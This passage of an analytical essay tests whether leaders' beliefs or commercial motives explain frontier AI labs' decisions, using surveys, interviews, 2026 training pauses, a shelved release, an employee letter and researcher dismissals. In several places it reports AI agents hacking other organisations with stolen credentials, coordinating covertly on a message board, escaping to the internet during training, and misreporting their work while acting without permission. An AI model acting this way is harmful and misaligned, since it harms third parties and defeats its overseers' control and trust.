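The clusters also don't match the utopian, accelerationist and corporate profiles, because they concern what AI is, not why people build it. Amodei and Yudkowsky would both fall under "agent", though Amodei runs a lab and Yudkowsky wants to shut AGI development down. A successionist, who would welcome AI replacing humanity, would fall under "agent" too. Andreessen, who wrote that AI has no desire to kill anyone, belongs with the "tool" statements, but so might a salesman who has no theory of progress. The clusters are relevant to one number in the earlier decision example, the risk of catastrophe. People who thought this risk was low wanted to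 go faster, which is consistent with that example.

There is only thin evidence for Field's suspicion that much scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the safety literature. Familiarity with instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as their own survival, correlated at only −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated. The few safety researchers surveyed could account for nearly all of that correlation. Their average agreement that the risks are overstated was about 1.4 standard deviations below everyone else's. If they were also two standard deviations more familiar with the concept, which is a guess, they alone would produce a correlation between −0.2 and −0.25, even if familiarity made no difference among the other respondents.

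Causation could also run the other way, since people who already fear AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Field tested whether reading changes opinions by giving each respondent one of four short passages, chosen at random. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not enough to show that the reading had any effect, and reading an excerpt for a few minutes is a weak test of how a year of study might change someone's views.

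### What larger surveys ask

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London emailed a survey to 99,516 authors of AI papers. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analyse the 4,260 usable replies, about 4% of the number invited, in *What are AI researchers worried about?* They believe it is the largest survey of AI researchers so far. Of the respondents, 87% thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks, compared with 57% of the British public in an official survey a year earlier.

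The team also asked people what worried them most about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, behind malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%). O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology. But respondents could give only one answer, and someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may still worry more about fraud next year. The team counted worries about alignment, advanced AI, loss of human agency and unspecified safety problems separately from existential risk, but even adding all of these brings the share to at most 12%.

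About half of the respondents (51%) agreed that AGI was inevitable, and 24% disagreed. Those who agreed were more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, and more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% against 1%). The published figures do not show whether the same individuals wanted speed and feared disaster, so they do not establish that these respondents fit the utopian profile of hurrying because somebody will build AGI anyway.

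Two surveys that O'Donovan and colleagues summarise relate more closely to the profiles. Bao and colleagues questioned 2,352 AI scientists and found that the largest group, 41%, expected both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public. Another 21% were simply positive. Amodei, who is hard to classify because he mixes hope and fear, therefore has the most common outlook in his profession. In a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 77% put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI directly, while the other 23% shared the priorities of a lab that exists to build AGI.

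The wording of survey questions affects how alarmed researchers appear. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked 2,778 published researchers for predictions, including the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5%, as reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the same association, read the questions and declined to take part, complaining that many of them took a doomer's point of view, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The London team makes a similar complaint, and its open question drew less alarmed answers.

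These surveys covered what researchers expect, fear and want, but not why they do their work. They also provide little evidence about frontier labs, because most respondents worked elsewhere. In the London survey, 77% of respondents were at universities or research organisations. Respondents from firms were more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI, but in other ways they resembled the academics. For example, 43% of them wanted companies to get explicit permission before training on people's work, compared with 47% of the academics.

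### Inside the labs

Evidence about the labs themselves comes mostly from interviews. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025, including seven researchers then at frontier labs and four who had left one. They asked about AI that does AI research and so speeds up its own improvement, which 20 of the 25 named among the most severe and urgent risks of AI.

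Researchers at the labs mostly saw a clear path to such systems, while the academics were divided and several saw major obstacles. This is hard to reconcile with O'Donovan and colleagues' argument that the people closest to a technology are the least certain about it. Although university researchers are also close to the science, lab researchers are closer to the newest models. One lab researcher who had since left said that people inside the labs remembered the objections of two and four years earlier, and that these had turned out to be false.

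Lab researchers also work where such beliefs are normal. They said that their leaders encouraged discussion of self-improving AI, whereas a doctoral student said that raising it in a university could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Participants from the labs also said that "deep believers" tend to leave academia and join the labs. Leahy makes a similar argument about how the race selects lab leaders. A survey that found strong beliefs inside a lab would therefore not show whether people had brought them or picked them up there.

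Field and colleagues also asked what labs would do with a model that could speed up AI research. People who expected secrecy mentioned competitive advantage in 12 interviews, scarce computing power in 10 and security in 6. The reasons for release included the need for money in 10 interviews and a company's business model or culture in 6. People who know the field well therefore explained the labs' likely conduct mainly by market position. A startup founder said that many researchers think mostly about superintelligence, but that their labs have to raise another $20 billion every year.

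A professor from China said that Chinese AI companies care about applications and making money, and give little thought to superintelligence. This is one academic's impression of a whole industry, but if it is right, the corporate profile fits Chinese companies better than it fits the American labs.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that works to protect AI employees who raise concerns, is running an anonymous survey of staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It is still inviting responses and has not yet published the report it promises. The questions cover what worries staff and what stops them from speaking up, so even the finished survey will provide little evidence about motives. Testing the profiles would also require comparing companies, which AIWI does not intend to do.

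### Why they build it

Jasmine Sun, a journalist who covers the culture of the AI industry from San Francisco, asked researchers at frontier labs about motives. She spoke off the record for about an hour with each of them, including both friends and strangers. She described her findings in a July 2026 episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast.

Sun asked them what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old who gets Bs at school. Almost all of them, libertarians and leftists alike, said they had no idea, and that there might not be many jobs left. It was also not unusual for them to put the chance that AI would kill everyone at around 10%. Sun, who says she probably would not build something she thought so dangerous, asked them why they did.

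The researchers' most common answer was utopian. They said AI will disrupt people's lives but, if it goes well, will also end disease, make goods extremely cheap and free people from work they dislike. Many also believed that somebody will build superintelligence whether or not they take part. They reasoned that if Anthropic dropped out, its rivals would continue, so a worried researcher might as well stay and make the product safer. Some wanted to secure their own finances before AI made labour worthless. They saw shares in a lab as the way to stay out of the "permanent underclass", the industry's phrase for the people left behind.

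One person can easily hold all three beliefs, and they support one another. The second uses the same reasoning about a rival as the earlier decision example, and it applies even more strongly to an employee than to a firm, since a lab can usually replace a researcher who leaves. But Sun also reports that labs offer pay packages of $100 million because so few people can do the work. A researcher worth that much to an employer cannot be sure that leaving would change nothing.

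The admissions about money are more credible than the talk of curing disease because they don't flatter the speaker. Some behaviour also supports them. A friend of Sun's at Berkeley told her that about half of the doctoral students in the friend's group were finishing early to take jobs at AI labs. Sun acknowledges that high salaries alone might explain this, but she thinks the fear of having no stake in the future also contributes.

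A smaller number of people did not much care whether humans stayed in control. One worried about a future in which "the monkeys are still running the show", meaning humans. Another, whom Sun calls very influential, was more interested in what AIs would do with one another in 1,000 years than in what would happen to people next year. These private remarks resemble what Sutton has said in public. Sun does not think the view is common in the labs, and she accepts that some of this talk, including the "permanent underclass", is partly an edgy joke.

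She did not draw her interviewees from a defined list of people. She does not say how many she interviewed or how many gave each answer, and nobody can check the quotations. "Most" and "a minority" are her impressions. She knows the field well, but she probably did not hear from people who distrust journalists.

Sun argues that beliefs matter because so few people can build frontier AI. She points out that Anthropic refuses to sell to Chinese companies although the market would reward such sales. Her other example is DeepMind, which had no product or business plan in its early days. Sun says Luke Nosek of the investment firm Founders Fund backed it because he thought AGI was possible, while Thiel thought the idea was crazy. Justen, however, credits Thiel with the investment. Both of Sun's examples concern founders and funders, so they show that a few powerful people's beliefs can matter,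 but not how much the beliefs of ordinary staff do.

### "Doomer" as an insult

Sun has written that "doomer" is the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley. On the podcast she narrowed this to investors and startups, where most people firmly believe that technological progress is good. To them, a doomer is someone who would have banned the Industrial Revolution. She says that Andreessen and Sacks use the word most loosely, and that they have taught the American right to associate AI safety with "woke" regulation.

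The opposite pose, which Sun calls "vice signalling", brings status. Her examples are the startups Mechanize, which promises to automate all human labour, and Cluely, whose slogan was "Cheat on everything". A founder who talks like this may be an accelerationist, or may only want attention and recruits. Either way, Sun thinks the fashion discourages impressionable young people from careers in AI safety.

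The label "doomer" does less damage inside the labs. Many people there share a doomer's worries, and Hinton's warnings have made technical safety work respectable. Safety also has commercial value, since customers do not want a model that ignores their instructions. Sun suspects that some executives exaggerate their concern for safety because the best researchers care about it. If so, a lab leader's warning may be better evidence of the staff's views than of the leader's own.

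What people tell an interviewer therefore depends partly on where they work. A startup founder loses face by admitting to fear, and an academic loses face by taking superintelligence seriously, while a lab researcher can discuss both openly. Some of the difference between the answers from labs and universities may reflect what people feel free to say.

### Technology founders before the boom

Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2018) show in *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* that people in the technology industry can share political values that money does not fully explain. They surveyed nearly 700 technology entrepreneurs, most of them millionaires. They ran this survey in February 2017 with names from the business database Crunchbase, according to Crooked Timber's *Silicon Valley Liberal-tarians*. For comparison, they also surveyed more than 1,100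 political donors, wealthy members of the public and students at Stanford.

The entrepreneurs overwhelmingly supported the Democrats. They were at least as liberal as Democratic donors on redistribution, trade and social issues, but their views on regulation closely resembled those of Republican donors. Computer science students at Stanford already shared many of these opinions, while biology students did not. Broockman and colleagues infer that the industry attracts people who like markets and entrepreneurs, and that financial interest only partly explains their views. Few of the students had a company to protect, though they could have been anticipating their future interests.

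Opposition to AI regulation is weak evidence of an accelerationist profile. Technology founders already disliked regulation five years before effective accelerationism existed, and many of them had no particular views on AI.

Since then the leaders have moved further to the right than their staff. About 80% of donations from the communications and electronics sector still went to Democrats in the 2024 cycle, according to Political Wire's *Democrats Try to Halt Silicon Valley's Swing to the Right* (2025), quoting the Wall Street Journal. But some former allies had turned against the party over its plans to regulate cryptocurrencies and AI. The 2017 survey had found the leaders closest to Republicans on regulation. The Benton Institute's *Silicon Valley workers learn to worry about their politics* reports that Zuckerberg and Pichai stood beside Trump at his inauguration, while workers at Meta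 and Alphabet had overwhelmingly backed Democratic candidates.

### Who answers

In both the surveys and the interviews, most researchers expressed a mix of hope and worry, and only a minority were strongly ideological. Most people invited to take the surveys did not respond, which weakens the survey evidence.

| Source | Date | People | Known frontier lab staff | Share of those invited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
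| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | 2,778 | Not reported separately | About 14% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | June and July 2024 | 4,260 | Not reported separately | About 4% |
| Field | Published 2025 | 111 | Not reported separately | About 10% |
| Field and colleagues | August and September 2025 | 25 | 7 current, 4 former | About 14% |
| Sun | By June 2026 | Not stated | All those interviewed | Unknown |

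Suppose that one researcher in five is a strong ideologue and 4% of all researchers answer a survey. If 2% of the ideologues and 4.5% of the others answer, ideologues make up 10% of the sample. If 8% of the ideologues and 3% of the others answer, they make up 40%. The overall response rate is 4% in both cases, so nobody could use it to tell them apart. Comparing known groups, such as countries or age groups, would not help much either if people don't respond because of their opinions, as Dietterich did not.

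This kind of selection can have an enormous effect. *Thousands of AI Authors* found a median risk of 5%, but *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of around 50% when organisers put nearly the same question to the audience of a public event about AI risk at Harvard. The audience were not all researchers and were asked more than two years later, but they had also chosen to spend their time on the subject. The same caution applies to the more than 1,200 lab employees who asked the American government in July 2026 to help prepare a slowdown (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), because nobody knows what the colleagues who did not sign think.

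The interview method may also partly explain the finding of mixed motives. People have time to give several reasons in an hour's conversation, and a researcher who joined a lab mainly for the money has an incentive to mention curing cancer as well. The jobs that researchers take, refuse and leave are better evidence, since they provide information even about people who never answer a survey.

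## Risk-taking by firms and their staff

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that its models had broken into other organisations' computer systems. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the incidents. OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's Claude hacked three organisations, Meta's model one and Google's Gemini three. The four firms' leaders have different ideological profiles, but all four firms had to deal with similar incidents within a few months.

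A utopian leader would be expected to accept a delay that makes AI safer, unless it lets a careless rival get ahead. An accelerationist would delay only if a court or government insisted. A corporate leader would delay when lawsuits, regulators or unhappy customers would cost more than the delay. The incidents also led to lawsuits and drew in regulators, so in 2026 the predictions for utopian and corporate leaders were often the same.

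### OpenAI's summer pause

OpenAI announced its pause first. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company stopped reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold and did smaller ones to check how the models behaved. It also extended its monitoring, which it estimated would add about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. It said the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

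OpenAI cited the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that its next model, Astra, was dangerously good at hacking. A utopian would accept both reasons. But TechSpot points out that just over a week earlier, Senator Bernie Sanders had threatened Senate action against companies that did not slow down. Florida's attorney general had been suing OpenAI since June. A company with no views about superintelligence would also want to stop its agents from breaking into other people's servers.

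Despite the pause, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 16 days after the announcement. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed. The two-week stop therefore fits the corporate explanation at least as well as the utopian one. The hold on the largest run is better evidence of conviction, because it delayed future models and had no announced end date. Heath (2026), who calls the monitoring "a substantial compute tax", thinks investors would have reacted strongly if OpenAI had been a public company. Because OpenAI was still private, its leaders had more freedom to follow their beliefs than they would have after a listing.

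Anthropic announced measures to slow down two weeks after OpenAI, although their leaders' fears would have suggested the reverse order. Heath considered three reasons why Anthropic had not acted first: its alignment work might be ahead of OpenAI's, its internal models might be less capable, or it might have seen warning signs it had not discussed. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company paused some training, moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and stopped developing new product features. The reassigned teams had to meet security criteria before they could return to their old work.

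Both firms acted after discovering their own break-ins, within about a month of disclosing them. The incidents therefore explain the timing better than either leader's ideological profile does.

OpenAI had to stop work again in September, after a research model in training exploited a flaw in the company's network settings and got limited access to the internet. It halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of the company's own account. The repeated halts show that OpenAI would interrupt valuable work when its controls failed, but not that it would do so while they appeared to work.

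### A shelved model

On 28 September, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing long tasks without help, but it was less honest about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead without asking users for permission and sometimes used outside tools when that could be unsafe. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, a syndicated Wall Street Journal report, calls this a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release for safety reasons.

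The cancellation came at a bad time commercially, the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, where the company had often presented new models. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that Anthropic launched a new model, Sonnet 5.5, on the day of the cancellation. A firm interested only in market share would have had a reason to release the model anyway.

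It also had reasons not to. Businesses do not want an agent that misreports its work, so dishonesty was a product defect as well as a danger. Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks, and a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue agents. OpenAI also had a substitute in GPT-6.1 Sol, an update of a different model, which it launched at the conference at a fifth of Astra's price, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. By late November it was bringing GPT-6.2 Sol to ChatGPT (MacRumors, 2026).

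Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described the decision as a trade-off. Training had made the model less "lazy", or less likely to give up when a task became difficult, but OpenAI also wanted it to stay within its instructions. A company can want both for commercial reasons. Altman told reporters in September that investing more in safety and monitoring "will allow us to continue to progress model capability a lot", according to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*. If he is right, the cautious choice is also the profitable one, except in the short term.

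The earlier scoring example used a hypothetical forecast that a utopian lab would postpone a model that failed a safety test. OpenAI did roughly that, but a forecaster who knew about the Florida lawsuit could also have predicted it. The shelving is still the best evidence among OpenAI's 2026 decisions that safety staff influenced a release, because they had to persuade the company to give up a finished product at a bad time.

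### Restricted releases

In April 2026, before any of these incidents became public, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected companies, including Apple, because the model could exploit security flaws as well as find them. The utopian explanation is that Anthropic gave up sales to the general public so that defenders could repair their software first. The commercial explanation is that large companies pay well, that a model too dangerous to sell openly attracts attention, and that a restricted release limits the risk of being blamed for an attack.

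OpenAI followed the example five months later by first offering GPT-6 Astra only to businesses, to give them time to fix vulnerabilities. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compares this to the handling of Mythos. AFP had put Amodei among the doomers and OpenAI in the cautious middle, yet Anthropic and OpenAI both limited access when their models became good enough at hacking.

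A leader's ideological profile is therefore not needed to explain restricted releases in general, but it may help explain which lab restricted one first. In April, Anthropic could not know whether OpenAI would match its restraint or take its customers. By September, OpenAI had seen that a lab could restrict its best model and remain among the leading labs.

### Ranking the firms

If profiles predicted conduct, the firms with the most worried leaders would be the most careful. One crude measure of a firm's care is how many of its employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", the statement in which lab staff asked the American government to help prepare ways to slow AI development. A copy made on 28 July (akrolsmir, 2026) lists 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Google and Meta have far more employees than the other two, so the difference in the share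 who signed is even larger.

This is the order the profiles predict, with Amodei's company first and Zuckerberg's last. Four firms can be ranked in 24 ways, so a random guess would be right about 4% of the time. But the firms' businesses predict the same order. Anthropic and OpenAI mainly sell AI, and a large share of their staff work on it directly. Most people at Google and Meta work on something else, so they had less reason to sign.

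Disclosure is another measure, and it ranks the firms less clearly. Google reported Gemini's break-ins in September, four months after they happened and only after the Wall Street Journal had asked about them. Anthropic found its three cases by searching 141,000 test runs, though it began searching after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI announced that attack itself, but Hugging Face had already detected it. Australia's prime minister complained that OpenAI took "way too long" to tell his government about another attack.

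The West has only about six frontier labs, too few to separate the effect of a leader's beliefs from the effects of a firm's size, products and history. Adding more measures does not solve this, because every measure compares the same few firms. A better test would need firms for which these explanations predict different behaviour, such as a lab with frightened leaders and very little money.

### The employee letter

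The July statement had 1,134 signatories when akrolsmir copied it, 267 of them (24%) anonymous. Signing carried little risk for most of the others, because they were publicly agreeing with company leaders. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement within hours, according to Fortune (2026). The anonymous signatories presumably thought they had more to lose.

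The request was also modest. Signatories wanted tools for slowing down to be available in case they were needed, and several said they did not want to use them yet. Danny Sawyer, a research scientist at Google, thought a badly planned attempt to slow down could do more harm than good. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advanced.

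Seventy people left comments, and many described a trap like the one in the race models. Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic wrote, "We can't do this unless everyone does." Swante Scholz of Google worried that his company was making catastrophe more likely. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called building AI smarter than people without knowing how to control it "insane and suicidal". All three were still working at the labs when they signed.

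Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, had a more practical purpose. He hoped that people in every lab, and in China, could coordinate once they knew that the others also wanted to slow down. In Farrell's model, cheap talk can help competitors coordinate in this way. So the statement could have mattered without proving that any signatory was sincere.

Roon, an X user whom many people believe to be an OpenAI researcher, called the August pauses a possible "success story" for the letter. He also wished the labs had acted before a loss of control instead of after it. The letter came out a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so we can't tell how much the letter contributed to the pauses.

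The letter had less visible effect at Meta. The company's chief scientist for AI, its director of alignment and dozens of other employees signed, but The Straits Times counts Zuckerberg, who runs the company, among the executives who want to go ahead at full speed. The signatures were therefore a poor guide to his position.

### One belief, two decisions

Besides signing, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years of work on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026) reports that he left two months before his shares in Anthropic vested and so gave them up. Duncan is scathing about the movement behind the warnings, which makes him a credible source for a fact in Coxon's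 favour.

Musk called the resignation a psy-op. Coxon may have wanted attention, and his post drew more than 100 million views within a day. But he could not count on that when he wrote it, and he was certain to lose his shares. In the terms of the earlier Bayesian example, this is a costly act that someone only pretending to be afraid would have been unlikely to perform.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and stayed at the company. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10% and says nobody at Anthropic has a plan yet for aligning superintelligence. He also believes the company is trying its best.

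Coxon and Hubinger seem to have agreed about the danger, but they differed over whether working at Anthropic reduces it. Their jobs may have encouraged that difference, because Coxon's work made models more capable while Hubinger's is meant to make them safer. A profile that records only how much an employee fears AI would therefore have predicted the same behaviour from both men and been wrong about one of them.

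### Three dismissals

At the start of October, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three researchers who worked on monitoring its models. The company said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers published a letter a week later, and Balesni wrote that he believed OpenAI had fired them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

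Korbak gave the most specific account. He said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that he considered talking to METR his job and received no further details. According to the letter, Balesni removed sensitive details from material before sharing it with people at other companies.

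OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to raising concerns. In CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, the company says there was a significant breach of trust that went beyond what the three had disclosed in their letter, and that it does not fire people for good-faith mistakes. It did not say what the breach was, so outsiders cannot check either account.

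Some evidence from before the dismissals favours OpenAI. Balesni posted on 10 September that AI was more than 10% likely to kill everyone, and Korbak wrote the next day that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so. Both still had their jobs three weeks later. But expressing fear differs from sharing information with outsiders, and a company might tolerate expressions of fear because they do it so little harm.

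The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with independent assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has since signed agreements giving METR and three other organisations deep access to its models and systems. This is slight evidence against the idea that it wanted to keep outsiders away. But OpenAI had promised such assessments to the White House, and California was suing it over an alleged culture of putting growth before safety, so it might have signed the agreements regardless of why it dismissed the researchers.

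The effect on the remaining staff is the same whoever is right. An employee who does not know exactly what the three did wrong may avoid outside evaluators altogether. The researchers said their former colleagues were already afraid. If they are, OpenAI could lose internal criticism that it sincerely wants.

### How worried people end up building AI

Without anyone planning it, a company can take risks that many of its employees oppose. This starts with hiring, because people who think a lab is reckless often don't apply, while people who believe in its work do. Others join for the money. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports, citing a source, that Amodei has worried that new staff come to Anthropic for the pay and not the mission.

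Staff who become worried after joining can leave, which makes those who remain less worried on average. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, said in 2024 that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on AGI safety were still there. In The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI*, he describes people "individually giving up", with no coordinated protest. More staff left in 2026, including OpenAI's heads of ethics and of safety systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

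But few of the people who left OpenAI stopped working on AI. Jan Leike, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Todor Markov left in 2024, and all three signed the July statement as Anthropic employees. John Schulman, a co-founder who also left that year, signed as chief scientist of another lab, Thinking Machines. Departures like these make the labs' staffs more different from one another, but they may not slow the industry at all, because the researchers take their skills with them.

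Growth can reduce the share of worried staff more than departures do. Suppose that 40 of a lab's 100 employees are seriously worried about AI. In one year, 20% of the worried staff leave and 5% of the others do. The lab then grows to 200 people, and one recruit in five is worried. The worried share falls from 40% to 27%, though nobody has changed their mind or lost a job over their opinions. Growth alone would have reduced it to 30%.

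An OpenAI employee gave much the same explanation in an online discussion of why staff and leaders disagree about extinction. The employee wrote that the company had roughly doubled in size every year and had acquired groups of people who brought the culture of Google or Amazon with them. Most staff, in this account, have no strong views about where AI is going and care about their pay, their colleagues and their families. The employee compared them to the average Amazon worker, whom nobody expects to have strong opinions about the future of delivery drones.

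This weakens the idea that OpenAI suppresses a worried majority, since that majority may not exist. But others in the discussion replied that the lack of strong views could result from filtering, because the employee had also said that many people who fear extinction refuse to join OpenAI or leave when they feel sidelined. Both accounts can be true, since a firm may start with believers, lose some of them, and then hire so many ordinary engineers that the remaining believers have little influence.

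Divided information also makes it harder for staff to object. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks and given its subjects to senior people in other teams. OpenAI told TNW that it had not disbanded the team and that the leaders in these areas all reported to Jain (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). Either arrangement could work well, but when specialists sit in separate teams, fewer people see all the warning signs together, and sometimes nobody sees them. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI did not seem to know that its agents had built a message board and used it to cooperate on the Hugging Face attack.

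The last reason is the belief that a rival would do worse. A worried employee may think that a weaker Anthropic would only mean a stronger OpenAI, or the reverse, and so take risks they dislike to help their company win. Anthropic reasons this way as a firm. *Anthropic Calls for Pause of Global AI Development* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the company said a worldwide slowdown would probably be good, but that if one company stopped, its rivals would race ahead. This belief also suited Anthropic's commercial interests, since it had just reached a valuation of $965 billion and filed for its stock market listing, according to *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* (Buntz, 2026).

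Employees at several labs think that theirs is the responsible one, and they cannot all be right. Each can still have a good reason to stay, because they only have to believe that their own lab is more careful than whichever one would replace it. As a result, most of the people working for the labs in the race are afraid of it.

### Promises that depend on rivals

A written policy can hold a company to its principles even if its staff and leaders change. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised stronger safeguards for more dangerous models. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, and the company committed to defining level 4 by the time its models reached level 3.

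In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections because its evaluators thought the model might help novices build biological weapons. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that the company had not fully kept the earlier promise. Anthropic's new policy described in general terms the abilities that would put a model at level 4, but did not set out the detailed tests that would warn of them. A spokesperson called the 2023 version of the policy outdated and pointed to a revision from October 2024.

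Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026, when it gave up its commitment to pause development if safety work fell behind, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* (2026). Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals* (2026) reports that under the new terms, Anthropic would delay a dangerous model only while it believed it had "a significant lead". OpenAI's framework has a similar exception. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, though it promises to first confirm that the risk has changed and to publicly acknowledge the adjustment.

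These exceptions resemble the race model in which every team knows the others' capabilities and the leading team takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. A utopian can defend them because a careful lab that stops alone may leave the future to a careless one. A corporate leader would also want them, to avoid losing customers. Anthropic's change of policy shows that its leaders' belief in the danger was not enough to make them keep a promise once it put them at a disadvantage, which could have been predicted from the company's market position alone. Because either motive would lead to the exceptions, the change does not show that the leaders stopped believing in the danger.

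Nine months later Anthropic did delay a model. In November 2026 Amodei announced that the company would start pretraining its next model in January, at least six weeks late, and move more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. He also pointed out that the leading American labs are often only a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, a six-week delay would use nearly half of it.

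This delay is better evidence of conviction than either company's pause in the summer, because no break-in forced it. But Anthropic was well placed to wait. It had raised $81 billion from its stock market listing less than two weeks earlier, OpenAI was also holding back its largest run, and customers would not notice a late start to training for some time. Outsiders also cannot check that the training would otherwise have begun in November. Chin and colleagues found that values were easier to see in a firm's spending when profits fell, and Anthropic has not yet faced a fall in profits.

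Anthropic took a commercial risk when it refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restriction. Semafor reports that the Pentagon reaffirmed its ban on Mythos on 3 September, the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, so Anthropic was still losing business months after the refusal. A reputation for principle may have won it some customers and recruits, but nobody could have been confident of that in advance. The ideological explanation therefore fits this case better than the commercial one.

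Anthropic's leaders gave way on pausing but stood firm on military use. One difference is how each choice would have affected their place in the race. Amodei and his colleagues could refuse the Pentagon on their own, and although they lost a large customer, they could still train the next model. An open-ended pause would have let OpenAI and Google pass them, whatever Anthropic's leaders wanted. Zuckerberg also has firm control of his company, but he faces no such conflict because competition rewards him for going as fast as he already wants to.

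Anthropic will face a harder test in January. If a rival has taken a clear lead by then and Anthropic's safeguards are still not ready, the profile predicts another delay, but an exception in Anthropic's policy allows it to start training.

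## Policy positions, lobbying and political money

A lab that slows down alone can lose customers to its rivals, but a law would slow the rivals too. A lab therefore gives up much less by asking for such a law than by delaying its own model, so asking is weaker evidence of what its leaders believe. Asking could even be profitable if the law held competitors back more than the lab.

### Four questions

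American AI companies disagree mainly about four policies: compulsory testing or licensing of powerful models, a federal law that overrides state AI laws (pre-emption), the open release of model weights, and a slowdown in AI development. The table shows the position each profile implies on each policy.

| Policy | Utopian | Accelerationist | Corporate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing or licensing | For, if it binds careless rivals too | Against | For, if the firm can bear the cost more easily than its rivals |
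| Federal override of state laws | Against, unless the federal rules are as strict | For | For, because one set of rules is cheaper than fifty |
| Open weights | Against, for dangerous models | For | For, if the firm sells chips or advertising; against, if it sells access to models |
| Slowdown | For, if rivals slow down too | Against | Depends on the firm's place in the race |

Commercial motives can explain almost any lab's support for a slowdown after the fact. A slowdown that applied equally to everyone could preserve the leading lab's advantage, while one that applied only to the most advanced models would help the labs that are behind. Answers to the override question distinguish the profiles better than support for a slowdown does, because a utopian and a profit-seeker at the same lab would usually answer it differently.

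### Where the companies stand

OpenAI and Google both sent the White House their proposals for its AI action plan in March 2025, and both wanted federal law to override state rules on frontier models. OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, and Google offers a family of small ones called Gemma, but both companies keep their best models closed.

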